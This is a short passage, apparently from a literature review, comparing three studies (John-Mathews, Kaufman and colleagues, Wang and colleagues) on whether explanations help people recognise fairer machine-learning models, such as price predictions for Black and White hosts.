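| Wang and colleagues | Predicted similar prices for Black and White hosts | Bids on individual listings |

The models are fair in different senses, since John-Mathews changed the inputs and the other researchers made the outputs more equal.

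To compare how well different kinds of explanation help people tell a fairer model from a less fair one, a study has to test several kinds on both models. Only John-Mathews did this. Kaufman and colleagues used one chart design, and Wang and colleagues used one kind of explanation and mostly averaged its effect over both models. None of the three studies combined ratings of a model's fairness with decisions about individual cases, so none could show whether the people who recognized the biased model also made fairer decisions with it.
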